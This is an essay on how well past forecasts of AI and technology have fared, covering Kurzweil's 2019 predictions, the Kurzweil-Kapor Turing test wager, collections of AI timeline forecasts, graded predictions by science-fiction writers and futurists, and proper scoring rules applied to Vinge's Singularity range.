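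The hardware items are closer. Kurzweil put the brain at 20 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's estimate, and expected a $4,000 computer to match it by 2019. That required 50 times as much computing per dollar as Moravec forecast, and about a decade sooner. A blog post, *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), compared this with an Apple desktop computer capable of 11 trillion operations a second and concluded that Kurzweil was about a thousand times too high. The gap was about 1,800-fold, but the Apple was a poor choice for the comparison. Kurzweil's $4,000, about $6,000 after inflation, could have bought five good graphics cards in 2019 with a combined speed of about 67 trillion operations a second, still 300 times too slow.

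By 2025, $4,000 in 1999 dollars was equivalent to about $7,700, nearly enough to buy four of Nvidia's RTX 5090 cards at list price. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, four cards reach about 420 trillion operations a second, still only 1/48 of the target. By the Nvidia measure that gives the highest speed, which uses 4-bit numbers and skips many of the zeros, they reach 13 quadrillion, two-thirds of the target. Luu refused to score the item because Kurzweil did not say what sort of calculation he meant.

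The AI and software items did better than any of these, mostly after the deadline. A commenter on Armstrong's first post noticed this in 2020, having already found Kurzweil better on software than on hardware and biology when marking his predictions for 2010. The commenter added that nobody extending the speech and translation methods of 1999 would have expected such results by 2019. Software may have done better partly because it is easier to distribute. A company can send a better translation program to a billion phones overnight, but a convincing sense of touch requires new machines that people have to buy and wear.

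However, Kurzweil was mostly wrong about how AI would work. He thought scientists would scan the brain, learn its methods and copy them into neural networks, and that a process resembling evolution would then wire the networks. But engineers took little from brain scans and trained the networks with backpropagation. His prediction about simulated teachers has also failed so far, though the software needed to try building them now exists.

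### Credit for being late

Several of the late successes are easy to date. Apple added live translation to its AirPods earphones in September 2025, and in the same month Meta began selling glasses that show captions and translations on a small display. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released a newer model, then restored it for paying customers within days because many users had grown attached to it. That summer the Velvet Sundown, a band whose music came from AI, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify. In 2026, four companies planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, largely on AI data centres, which made the prediction about neural networks look much better than it had seven years earlier.

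Kurzweil expected most meetings and lessons to be remote by 2019. This was false that year but true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person, and many went back to doing so. Kurzweil could use his method to estimate when something would become possible, but not whether people would want it.

One of Armstrong's readers suggested that Kurzweil's predictions might come true late, giving a 15% chance that everything would arrive ten years late and a 25% chance that everything would take twice as long as he expected. Under either idea, the 2009 predictions would come true in 2019. The 2019 predictions would come true in 2029 with a ten-year delay, or in 2039 if they took twice as long. Kurzweil's most important date, 2029 for human-level AI, would move to 2039 with a ten-year delay, or to 2059 if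 the thirty years he allowed were doubled.

Neither rule fits what has happened. Translation and computer-made art arrived about six years late, sooner than either rule implies, while nanotube circuits and lifelike touch have made little progress. Armstrong doubted from the start that the delay would be uniform. Another reader used statistics to look for groups of predictions with similar marks in Armstrong's data and found no clear pattern, but said the method might contain a mistake. An average delay calculated from the whole list would therefore be a poor guide to AI.

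A prediction that comes true late deserves some credit, but only up to a limit. Armstrong noticed that most of Kurzweil's predictions would stay true once they came true, because people rarely abandon a useful invention. If a grader accepts any delay, Kurzweil's score can only go up, and he can never be wrong about anything physically possible. Being six years late on translation is a modest error for a twenty-year forecast, especially if experts in 1999 expected it to take much longer. But that comparison has to use what other people actually predicted, because Kurzweil tends to supply his critics' forecasts himself and make them extreme.

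### The wager with Mitch Kapor

Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The bet was the first on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's website for public predictions. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

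Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on detailed rules in advance. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text for two hours per candidate. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. If no computer has met both conditions by the end of 2029, Kapor wins.

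These terms rule out most of the arguments about Kurzweil's lists. The bet covers one event, so nobody can split it, join it to another, or choose which predictions to count. The result also doesn't depend on what "common" or "in use" means. The deadline is strict too. In his 2010 review, Kurzweil described a film of his in which an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepted that Kapor would then win the money, but said his own vision would still be the "essentially correct" one, because Kapor was implying that Kurzweil was wrong by centuries. But by taking the bet, Kapor committed himself only to the claim that no AI would pass by 2029, and a pass in 2033 is consistent with that.

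Language models have since passed a much shorter test. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a shy young person fluent in internet slang, and 36% of the time without those instructions. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so some of the judges were easy to fool.

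How much this helps Kurzweil depends on how two hours of questioning would change the result. If each of the wager's judges has the same independent chance *p* of taking the computer for a person, the computer has a *p*²(3 − 2*p*) chance of fooling at least two of the three. That is 82% if *p* is 73%, and 30% if *p* is 36%. The study's figures do not apply directly to the wager, because the study's judges chose between two candidates and had a fraction of the time. In two hours, a careful judge can check whether a life story is consistent, return to an earlier subject, and notice if a supposedly ordinary person knows too much.

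At the end of 2026 the bet has three years left, and there is no public sign that any computer has taken the test under its rules. In 2024 Kurzweil repeated his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. The models of 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4.5, but their makers train them to be helpful assistants and to admit that they are machines, so somebody would have to prepare one to pass as a person for hours. Even if a machine capable of passing exists by 2029, Kapor will win the bet if nobody enters it.

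## What collections of old forecasts show

Kurzweil's lists show how well one man predicted technology. Researchers have also pooled forecasts from many people to test whether people in general can predict when machine intelligence will arrive, or predict anything several decades ahead. Most of these collections are small, and some kinds of forecaster were easier to find than others.

### Ninety-five dates for AI

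The best-known collection came from Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, for which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong and Sotala expected poor results before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and when they soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts AI thirty years ahead has almost none of these advantages. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from insight. Project managers can often estimate how long a large but familiar job will take, such as making a video game, but nobody can say when a missing idea will turn up. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis,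 because mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. A forecast like Moravec's treats AI as grind, so it needs an argument that no new ideas are required. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left this argument out.

To make the forecasts comparable, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the 50% year if the forecaster gave one. If the forecast was for a machine somewhat below or above human level, he used its date unchanged. This makes the data easy to plot but can misrepresent individual forecasts. For example, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, a year he never singled out. A scorer using that year would already have marked him wrong, although his deadline is still four years away.

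The predicted dates were widely scattered, often fifty years apart. The only clear cluster was 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. That range contained 21 of the 62 forecasts by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of special skill and might be guessing like everyone else.

The samples are too small to support much of that. With 62 forecasts in one group and 33 in the other, chance could easily produce a gap of 15 or 20 percentage points, or hide one. Two groups can also predict AI equally far in the future and still differ in accuracy, as the paper acknowledges.

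Fifteen forecasts had already failed by 2012, and they had looked about as far ahead as the rest. The paper took this as a hint that newer forecasts suffered from the same errors. But if people always say that human-level AI is twenty years away, and it arrives in 2030, those who said so in 2010 will have been right, even if they reasoned no better than those who said so in 1960. The clustering of forecasts at about the same distance is a good reason to think that such dates contain little information about AI, but it does not show that any particular date is wrong.

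AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later corrected and reanalysed the database. For each forecast, it recorded the last year by which the forecaster thought AI was less likely than not to have arrived, and the first year by which they thought it was more likely than not. It found that people working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did.

### Predicting within a lifetime

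A popular explanation for such dates is that forecasters hope to live to see the event. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected all the public predictions she could find that people would copy their minds into computers, and plotted the predicted dates against the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) quotes her colleague Rodney Brooks as saying that the years matched in every case. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, named the pattern after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

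Armstrong and Sotala tested whether predicted dates cluster around the forecaster's expected death, using 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of it, about 18% would have fallen in that band, so the dates hardly cluster there.

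Both findings could be right, because Maes chose people who predicted a way to escape death, and they had the strongest motive for wishful thinking. A looser version of the claim, that people expect AI at some point before they die, is harder to test, because a healthy 35-year-old who says "twenty years" has predicted AI within his lifetime whatever his motives.

A better test is whether younger people give later dates, and among the early forecasters they did not. Vinge, born in 1944, set his outer limit at 2030, when he would have been 85 or 86. Kurzweil and Moravec, both born in 1948, chose years in which they would be about 80. These three fit the pattern fairly well. But Yudkowsky, born in 1979, chose 2021, when he would be about 42. He could have chosen a date thirty years later and still hoped to live to see the Singularity.

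### Experts and outsiders

In their 2014 study, Armstrong and colleagues looked closely at five famous predictions instead of counting many. These were the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field; the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI in the 1960s; John Searle's "Chinese Room"; Kurzweil's list; and Omohundro's drives.

Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. He meant the story to show that running a program is not enough for understanding, so it contains no direct predictions. Armstrong and colleagues extracted some predictions from it, but these were mostly criticisms of the AI research of the time.

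Anyone who chose between the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus by their credentials would have chosen wrong. The organizers of the Dartmouth conference were leading scientists who proposed to make significant progress in a single summer, while Dreyfus was an outsider who antagonized the whole field. Armstrong and colleagues judged that the Dartmouth proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, yet it was badly wrong and Dreyfus was largely right.

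Muehlhauser (2016) reached a similar view of Dreyfus in a review of old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. He had expected little from a critic who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he decided its criticisms of the AI methods of the time were mostly correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had rarely responded to the report, and when they did, they often misstated it. Muehlhauser admitted he could not be sure the report would have persuaded him in 1965, when he would not have known what happened next.

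He also found a forecast by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon suggested in 1961 that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which groups of components work together and no single component has an easily described job. This fairly describes a modern neural network. In 1963 he added that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells within a decade or two, because the existing ones had a few thousand cells at most and nobody knew how to wire up a larger one. He was right about that too. His forecast was one of the best of the period, but it would not appear in a collection of dates because he gave no date for human-level AI.

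Armstrong and colleagues also proposed testing forecasts that extend a historical pattern by asking whether the pattern would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Hanson, for example, treated the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series from which one can estimate the date and speed of the next great change. But industry might have come much later if Europe had lacked coal. If coal mattered as much as historians think, Hanson's series depends partly on luck. Moore's law does better, because it seems to require little more than a market economy and no collapse. The test exposes hidden assumptions, but a pattern that passes can still end.

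### Who is in the collection

Muehlhauser's most important finding concerns the forecasters in the Singularity Institute's database. He sorted the 65 individual forecasts in the version he used:

| Group | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| A close circle of futurists from the 1990s | 18 |
| People interviewed by Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |
| Others | 19 |

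The first three groups account for 46 of the 65 forecasts, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser gives 29 for the last group, but that would make the total 75.)

The futurists met on mailing lists such as the Extropians' or regularly talked to people who did. Kruel, a transhumanist, interviewed a more varied group, including Legg, the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. But his interviewees all answered much the same questions at about the same time, mostly for LessWrong, a website created by Yudkowsky's institute. Contractors for the same institute had assembled the database. Muehlhauser suspected that people with other contacts, for example in machine learning, would have found a rather different set of forecasts.

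The database contains only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three projected computer power forward until it matched an estimate of the brain's, so they are one line of evidence rather than three.

In June 1999 Yudkowsky told another member of the Extropians' email list that "the estimate" for copying a human mind into a computer was 2040 at the current rate of progress, and that this sounded about right to him. A later collector could record 2040 as Yudkowsky's own forecast, though he was passing on a number from somewhere else.

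A standard formula gives an idea of how much such borrowing matters. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *r*, their average is worth only as much as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters.

Nobody has measured *r* for the 1990s futurists. If it was 0.5, the 18 forecasts are worth about two independent ones, and if it was 0.2, about four. So the claim that many thinkers independently predicted the early 21st century fails for this group. They may still have been right, because a shared argument can be good, but the number of people repeating it adds little to its strength.

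Collections of published dates also leave out people who doubted those dates. In Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, a member of the Extropians' list from the late 1990s recalls that he used to find the projected timelines unrealistically optimistic, though recent AI has made him much more hopeful about rapid progress. Some members expressed doubts at the time. In a post called *PREDICTION*, one recommended an old article of overconfident forecasts by a writer named Stine to anyone who liked to attach dates to predictions. The member wrote "Good move" about Stine giving no year for a lunar colony pictured in the article.

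### The survey of 1972

Surveys can reach people who would never publish a forecast. The earliest known survey on human-level AI, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven per cent said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years.

The fifty years ended in 2022, when no machine was close to human level on any of the three readings of arrival, so the largest group of respondents was right, although most respondents were wrong. The respondents' answers were much more cautious than the famous quotations from the period. The survey did not ask how confident they were.

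Muehlhauser found that some of the quotations are also unreliable. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a rebuttal. The article also misnamed its subject, the robot Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and services that involve meeting other people.

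I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would happen in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years, a delay of two years for every year that had passed.

According to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in a narrow field, such as configuring computer orders. People who say AI researchers have promised human-level machines in every decade are therefore conflating hype about expert systems with hype about human-level AI.

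### Seven Extropians in 1995

In 1995, seven Extropians, including Drexler and Nick Szabo, estimated when various technologies would arrive, such as indefinite biological lifespans and machines that would eat asteroids and reproduce. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok revisited their answers in 2023.

Drexler did worst of the seven. One critic summarized him as predicting that, by 2026, people would have complete molecular assemblers, revive patients frozen after death, upload minds, and run a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. At the end of 2026, none of this has happened, and no one has an indefinite lifespan.

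These failures are not independent. A working assembler was supposed to repair frozen brains, scan living ones and build spacecraft cheaply, so Drexler's belief in early nanotechnology probably accounts for most of his errors. Kurzweil similarly lost several marks because of one mistaken belief about virtual reality. The seven had also spent years reading one another, so their estimates have the same weakness as the larger collection.

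One of Drexler's defenders suggested that if everything on the list came true within the next thirty years, Drexler would have been wrong by only a factor of two, which would mostly count as a success. Drexler's critic offered to eat a hat if more than one of the predictions came true by then. The defence is too generous about the dates, since Drexler gave people thirty years to prepare for things that would have taken sixty. He had done much better with a shorter-term forecast about information. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he predicted that a worldwide system of linked documents could be available within a decade, and the World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991.

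### Feasible, but when?

Forecasts of other technologies have a similarly mixed record. Muehlhauser (2014) tracked down many old predictions. His impression, given in *Futurism's Track Record*, was that educated opinion nearly always underestimates what will become technically possible. Futurists judge this much better, as long as they respect known physics. But they are often too optimistic about dates and poor at predicting a technology's social effects or which inventions will succeed as products.

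A reader of his essay gave airships as an example. Inventors described them in the 17th century and flew one in the 19th, so the people who thought them feasible were right. Forecasters also expected them to capture cities, sink navies and transform travel. These predictions failed because of details such as wind drag and the strength of the frame, which were hard to foresee before anyone had built large airships.

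Muehlhauser presented his summary as an impression rather than a count. It also depends on how he scored forecasts of technologies whose feasibility was still undecided, including AGI. He treated these forecasts as doing well if informed opinion had been moving towards them. That is a reasonable stopgap, but opinion can change because of fashion, and the futurists themselves may have influenced it.

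### Three novelists

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can foresee events so far ahead. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he wanted a count of how often past predictions had come true. He commissioned Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

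Arb left out the fiction and collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's essays, books and interviews. It searched these for predictions and marked each one as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to support it. Karnofsky used only predictions about events at least thirty years ahead. Most of them had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

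About half of Asimov's predictions were right. In 1964 he correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their telephones to study documents and read from books. He was wrong that ground vehicles would float a foot or two above the road. Clarke had a similar success rate, but Karnofsky found his correct predictions less impressive. Heinlein was right about 35% of the time, and some of his correct predictions were very easy, such as that there would be no time travel. He also predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that they would have conquered it, so one of the two had to be right.

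Arb, to its credit, paid people to find errors, and readers disputed many of its marks. Heinlein predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader objected. The reader still considered it clearly wrong. Another reader asked why Asimov had predicted permanent cities in space within ten years, and Arb removed that prediction from the scored set because its date was unclear.

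Karnofsky concluded that the three novelists' record was mediocre but far from hopeless, even though they seemed to have put very little effort into their predictions. He thought modern AI forecasters, who survey experts and state probabilities, should do better than the novelists. One reader guessed that the forecasters would do somewhat worse, because people who write official-looking reports care too much about seeming respectable.

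### The professionals

The best evidence on that point concerns Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two professional futurists. Their 1967 book, *The Year 2000*, listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright, who had the list assessed for a 2002 paper, reported that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. For computers and communications, the figure was about 80%, far higher than for the rest. On this evidence, the professionals did about as well as Asimov, although nobody has rated the difficulty of both sets of predictions on the same scale.

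Whether 45% is a bad score depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. Muehlhauser took "very likely" to mean a probability of 90% to 95%. If that is what they meant, they expected at least 90 of the hundred innovations and got 45, so they were grossly overconfident. But Muehlhauser admits in his evaluation for Open Philanthropy that it is hard to imagine they expected nearly all of these forecasts to come true, because so many were radical and specific. If they privately gave each innovation an even chance, they expected about 50, which is close to the actual result, and "very likely" was a misleading way to describe their view.

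Karnofsky mentions two more papers, in which the predictions had overall success rates of 76% and 37%, and says that these rates mean little unless we know how hard the predictions were.

### Why Arb and Luu disagree

Luu's results seem to be evidence about a different activity. For the comparison in which Kurzweil scored 7%, Luu took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Buckminster Fuller, the architect known for geodesic domes, got every checkable prediction wrong. He expected people to travel by radio because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies. Many of the predictions of Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were too vague to score, and Luu found that Toffler often declared a trend permanent just before it stopped.

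Luu blamed these writers' reliance on one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, which they applied to subjects they knew only superficially. He also objected that they seldom examined their past mistakes. He thought Karnofsky was far too generous in describing a record like Kurzweil's as between "mediocre" and "fine".

Arb and Luu disagree partly because they graded different kinds of people. Arb graded novelists who had picked up many separate ideas about the future. Luu graded men famous for a particular vision of it, so dozens of predictions failed together if the vision was wrong.

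Arb and Luu also used different rules. Arb could count an undated prediction by assigning it a time span, while Luu threw out whatever he considered too vague and read the rest strictly. Clarke wrote in 1964 that, perhaps within fifty years, a man could conduct his business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Arb marked this correct, and Karnofsky defended it by assuming that Clarke meant a business call. A strict grader could mark it wrong because of the time difference alone. Other predictions, such as Asimov's about reading documents on a telephone, would pass under any rule.

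Neither percentage accounts for how bold the predictions were. Suppose a writer makes 20 daring predictions with a 10% chance each and 20 safe ones with a 90% chance each. He can expect 2 successes from the first set and 18 from the second, a total of 50%, the same as Asimov. A writer who makes only the daring predictions can expect to score 10%, though he is just as good at making them. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100% from Luu, mainly by betting against other people's extravagant claims. Arb rated predictions by difficulty to try to account for boldness, but the hardest category turned out to be very small. Asimov had only one incorrect prediction among the difficult ones that concerned technology alone and had a definite date.

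Luu did find some people who predicted well under his strict rules, though he chose them from memory and warned that this could bias the comparison. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got 50%. Bill Gates and his senior colleagues at Microsoft gave dates too vague to score, but Luu thought their picture of the future was uncannily accurate. He attributed this to their deep knowledge of their industry and a constant supply of information about it. Better opportunities to learn may explain why Yegge and Gates did well when AI experts did no better than journalists. They could regularly see from new products which of their ideas had been wrong, while people predicting human-level AI in the 1990s had no earlier arrival of it to learn from.

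## How to score vague and unresolved forecasts

Like Arb and Luu, anyone who grades an old forecast has to choose some rules. A scorer can make these choices in a fixed order and publish them, so that readers can see which choice produced the grade:

1. Copy the original wording, with the sentences around it and the date of publication.
2. Write down the event, the deadline and the forecaster's confidence. If one of them is missing, say so before filling it in.
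3. List the meanings that a fair reader could have given the words when they appeared.
4. Score the forecast separately on each reading.
5. Report all the scores, including how far apart they are.

Alan Turing's 1950 forecast is a good test of the procedure. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play his imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Armstrong and colleagues describe this in one place as a 30% pass rate by 2000 and in another as the claim that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000. The second version omits the five-minute limit and the 30% pass rate.

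Turing's forecast for 2000 was wrong on either reading, but the reading determines how late the milestone came. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which claimed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of the judges at a London contest that it was human in five-minute chats. That met the 30% standard about 14 years late, though the judges made allowances for the boy's English. If passing means that judges pick the machine as the human at least half the time, GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, about 25 years late.

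The sentences around a forecast can also change its grade. Robert Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because it took him to mean travel for large numbers of people. In the discussion under Karnofsky's article, a reader objected that Sputnik flew eight years later. The reader then checked his own copy of the book and found the sentence in a passage about hospitals on the Moon for the elderly, which made Arb's reading much more plausible.

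The same reader and Arb's data collector never agreed about another Heinlein line from 1949, which said that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, "C.O.D. It's yours when you pay for it." The collector thought "cash on delivery" meant a trip so ordinary that nobody pays in advance. The reader thought it meant that only money stood in the way. The forecast is false under the collector's interpretation. It is hard to test under the reader's, because nobody has paid for a crewed trip to another planet. A table can record both results without deciding which interpretation is right.

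A vague forecast can still be scored if every fair reading gives the same result, which is why the forecasts that had expired by 2026 were easy to mark. But a scorer might invent a reading to get the result he wants. Armstrong and colleagues warn against stretching an opponent's claim and shrinking one's own, and they admit that a claim extracted from a text may be one its author would reject. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a machine could never match a human mind, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a testable prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. Lucas believed something much stronger, so if the prediction failed, that would count against the extracted claim and only indirectly against him.

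### Vague forecasts and mis-specified ones

A forecast is vague if it had several possible meanings when it appeared, and mis-specified if its meaning was clear then but its terms don't fit what happened later.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019, for Open Philanthropy) quotes several vague forecasts from 1964. One was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser asks whether that means thousands, millions or billions of people. The forecast was right if it means thousands, and probably right if it means millions, since France's Minitel network had millions of users by 1991. It was wrong if it means billions, because the internet didn't reach its first billion users until about 2005. Another 1964 forecast was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Deep Blue would count if playing chess well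 is enough, but no machine would count if general intelligence is required.

He also lists forecasts that he considers precise enough to judge. One, from 1987, was that 52.0% of women aged 15 to 64 in Germany would be registered as employed in 1990. The wording was clear in 1987, but East and West Germany united in October 1990, and East German women were much more likely to have jobs. The forecaster almost certainly meant West Germany, so a scorer can use West German figures. Another forecast, from 1967, concerned power capacity in the European Economic Community in 2000. The Community had six members in 1967, and its successor had fifteen by 2000.

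A forecast can give precise numbers and still be ambiguous about what they measure. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon. New cars that year averaged about 28.5, within the range, but all cars on the road averaged about 22.

Forecasts of human-level AI are vague and have also become mis-specified. Most of the early writers expected machines to reach human ability in nearly everything at about the same time, so they didn't specify what would count as arrival if the abilities came separately. The three readings of arrival fill that gap, but they give different results, and none is exactly what Vinge or Moravec had in mind. A scorer should therefore report the result for each reading instead of choosing one and calling it the original forecast.

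New forecasts can avoid some of this trouble by naming a judge in advance. Muehlhauser describes a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of low-energy nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Nobody could define "convincing", so the question named two people to settle it and a panel of three physicists to vote if they disagreed. People who answer such a question, however, are partly forecasting how the judges will behave.

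Regular review also helps. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every New Year's Day for 32 years. He labelled each one "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or not in his lifetime, which he assumed would end in 2049. In his second review, Brooks (2020) marked predictions that were too optimistic in one colour and those that were too pessimistic in another, so that the two kinds of error could not cancel out.

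Brooks's terms still needed interpretation within two years. He had predicted no driverless taxi service in a major American city before 2022, and in 2019 Waymo started carrying passengers without a driver in Chandler, Arizona. Brooks ruled that this didn't count, because Chandler, the country's 84th largest city, was not a major one and people still supervised the cars remotely. He had also predicted that no service would let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. Waymo opened such a service to the public in San Francisco in June 2024. On a plain reading, Brooks was eight years too pessimistic, though he could again object that Waymo's staff give the cars some remote help.

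### Two proper scoring rules

Once a scorer has decided what a forecast means, the forecaster's confidence determines how bad a miss is, as it did for Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations. A formula can score a forecast that gives a numerical probability, but old forecasts usually have only words such as "likely", which different people use for very different probabilities.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is

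(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Zero is perfect, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

This rule is *proper*, meaning that a forecaster can expect the best score by stating the probability he actually holds. Suppose he privately believes the probability is *q* but states *p*. His expected score is

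*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term depends only on his belief, so he cannot change it. The term before it is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so any exaggeration or hedging makes his expected score worse.

Without the square, the score would no longer reward forecasters for stating what they believe. If the penalty were just the distance between *p* and *o*, someone who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so he would do best by claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, he expects 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Counting hits has the same fault as the simple distance, because a confident hit and a hesitant one earn the same score. According to Muehlhauser, even some studies that planned to check their forecasts did not use a proper scoring rule.

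The logarithmic score is

log₂ (the probability given to what happened).

It is zero for someone who was certain and right, −1 for someone who gave the outcome 50%, and −2 for 25%. The unit is the bit, and a lead of one bit means that the leader gave the actual outcome twice the probability his rival did. A forecaster who believes *q* and states *p* expects

*q* log₂ *p* + (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

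The slope of this expected score with respect to *p* has the same sign as *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal, and negative when *p* is above *q*. The expected score therefore peaks at *p* = *q*, so this rule is also proper.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme confidence. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets a logarithmic score of negative infinity, which later forecasts can't offset.

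Overconfident experts can score no better on their boldest forecasts than if they had refused to commit themselves, even when they know something about the subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that when the experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. Someone who states 90% in such cases gets an average Brier score of 0.2² + 0.21 = 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50% every time. His average logarithmic score is −1.10 bits, slightly worse than the −1 he would get for 50%.

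Neither formula gives any credit for a near miss when applied to a single deadline. The ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for dates, does. The scorer takes the forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by the end of each year, computes a Brier score for each, and adds them up. A forecaster certain of 2030 scores 3 if the event comes in 2033 and 30 if it comes in 2060, because each year-end he gets wrong adds 1. The rule requires a full set of yearly probabilities, which hardly any of the early forecasters supplied.

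### Vinge against a sceptic

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probability, so the scorer has to assume one. If "surprised" means a 5% chance before 2005 and 5% after 2030, with the remaining 90% spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, each of those years gets 3.46%. A hypothetical sceptic who spreads only 5% over the same years gives each one 0.19%, and puts the other 95% on a later date or never.

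At the end of 2026, with no machine that surpasses people in general, four years of the range are left. Vinge gave this outcome a probability of 4 × 3.46% + 5%, or about 19%. The sceptic gave it 4 × 0.19% + 95%, or about 96%.

| Outcome | Vinge | Sceptic | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival by the end of 2026 | 18.8% | 95.8% | Sceptic, by 2.3 bits |
| Arrival in 2029 | 3.46% | 0.19% | Vinge, by 4.2 bits |
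| No arrival by the end of 2030 | 5% | 95% | Sceptic, by 4.2 bits |

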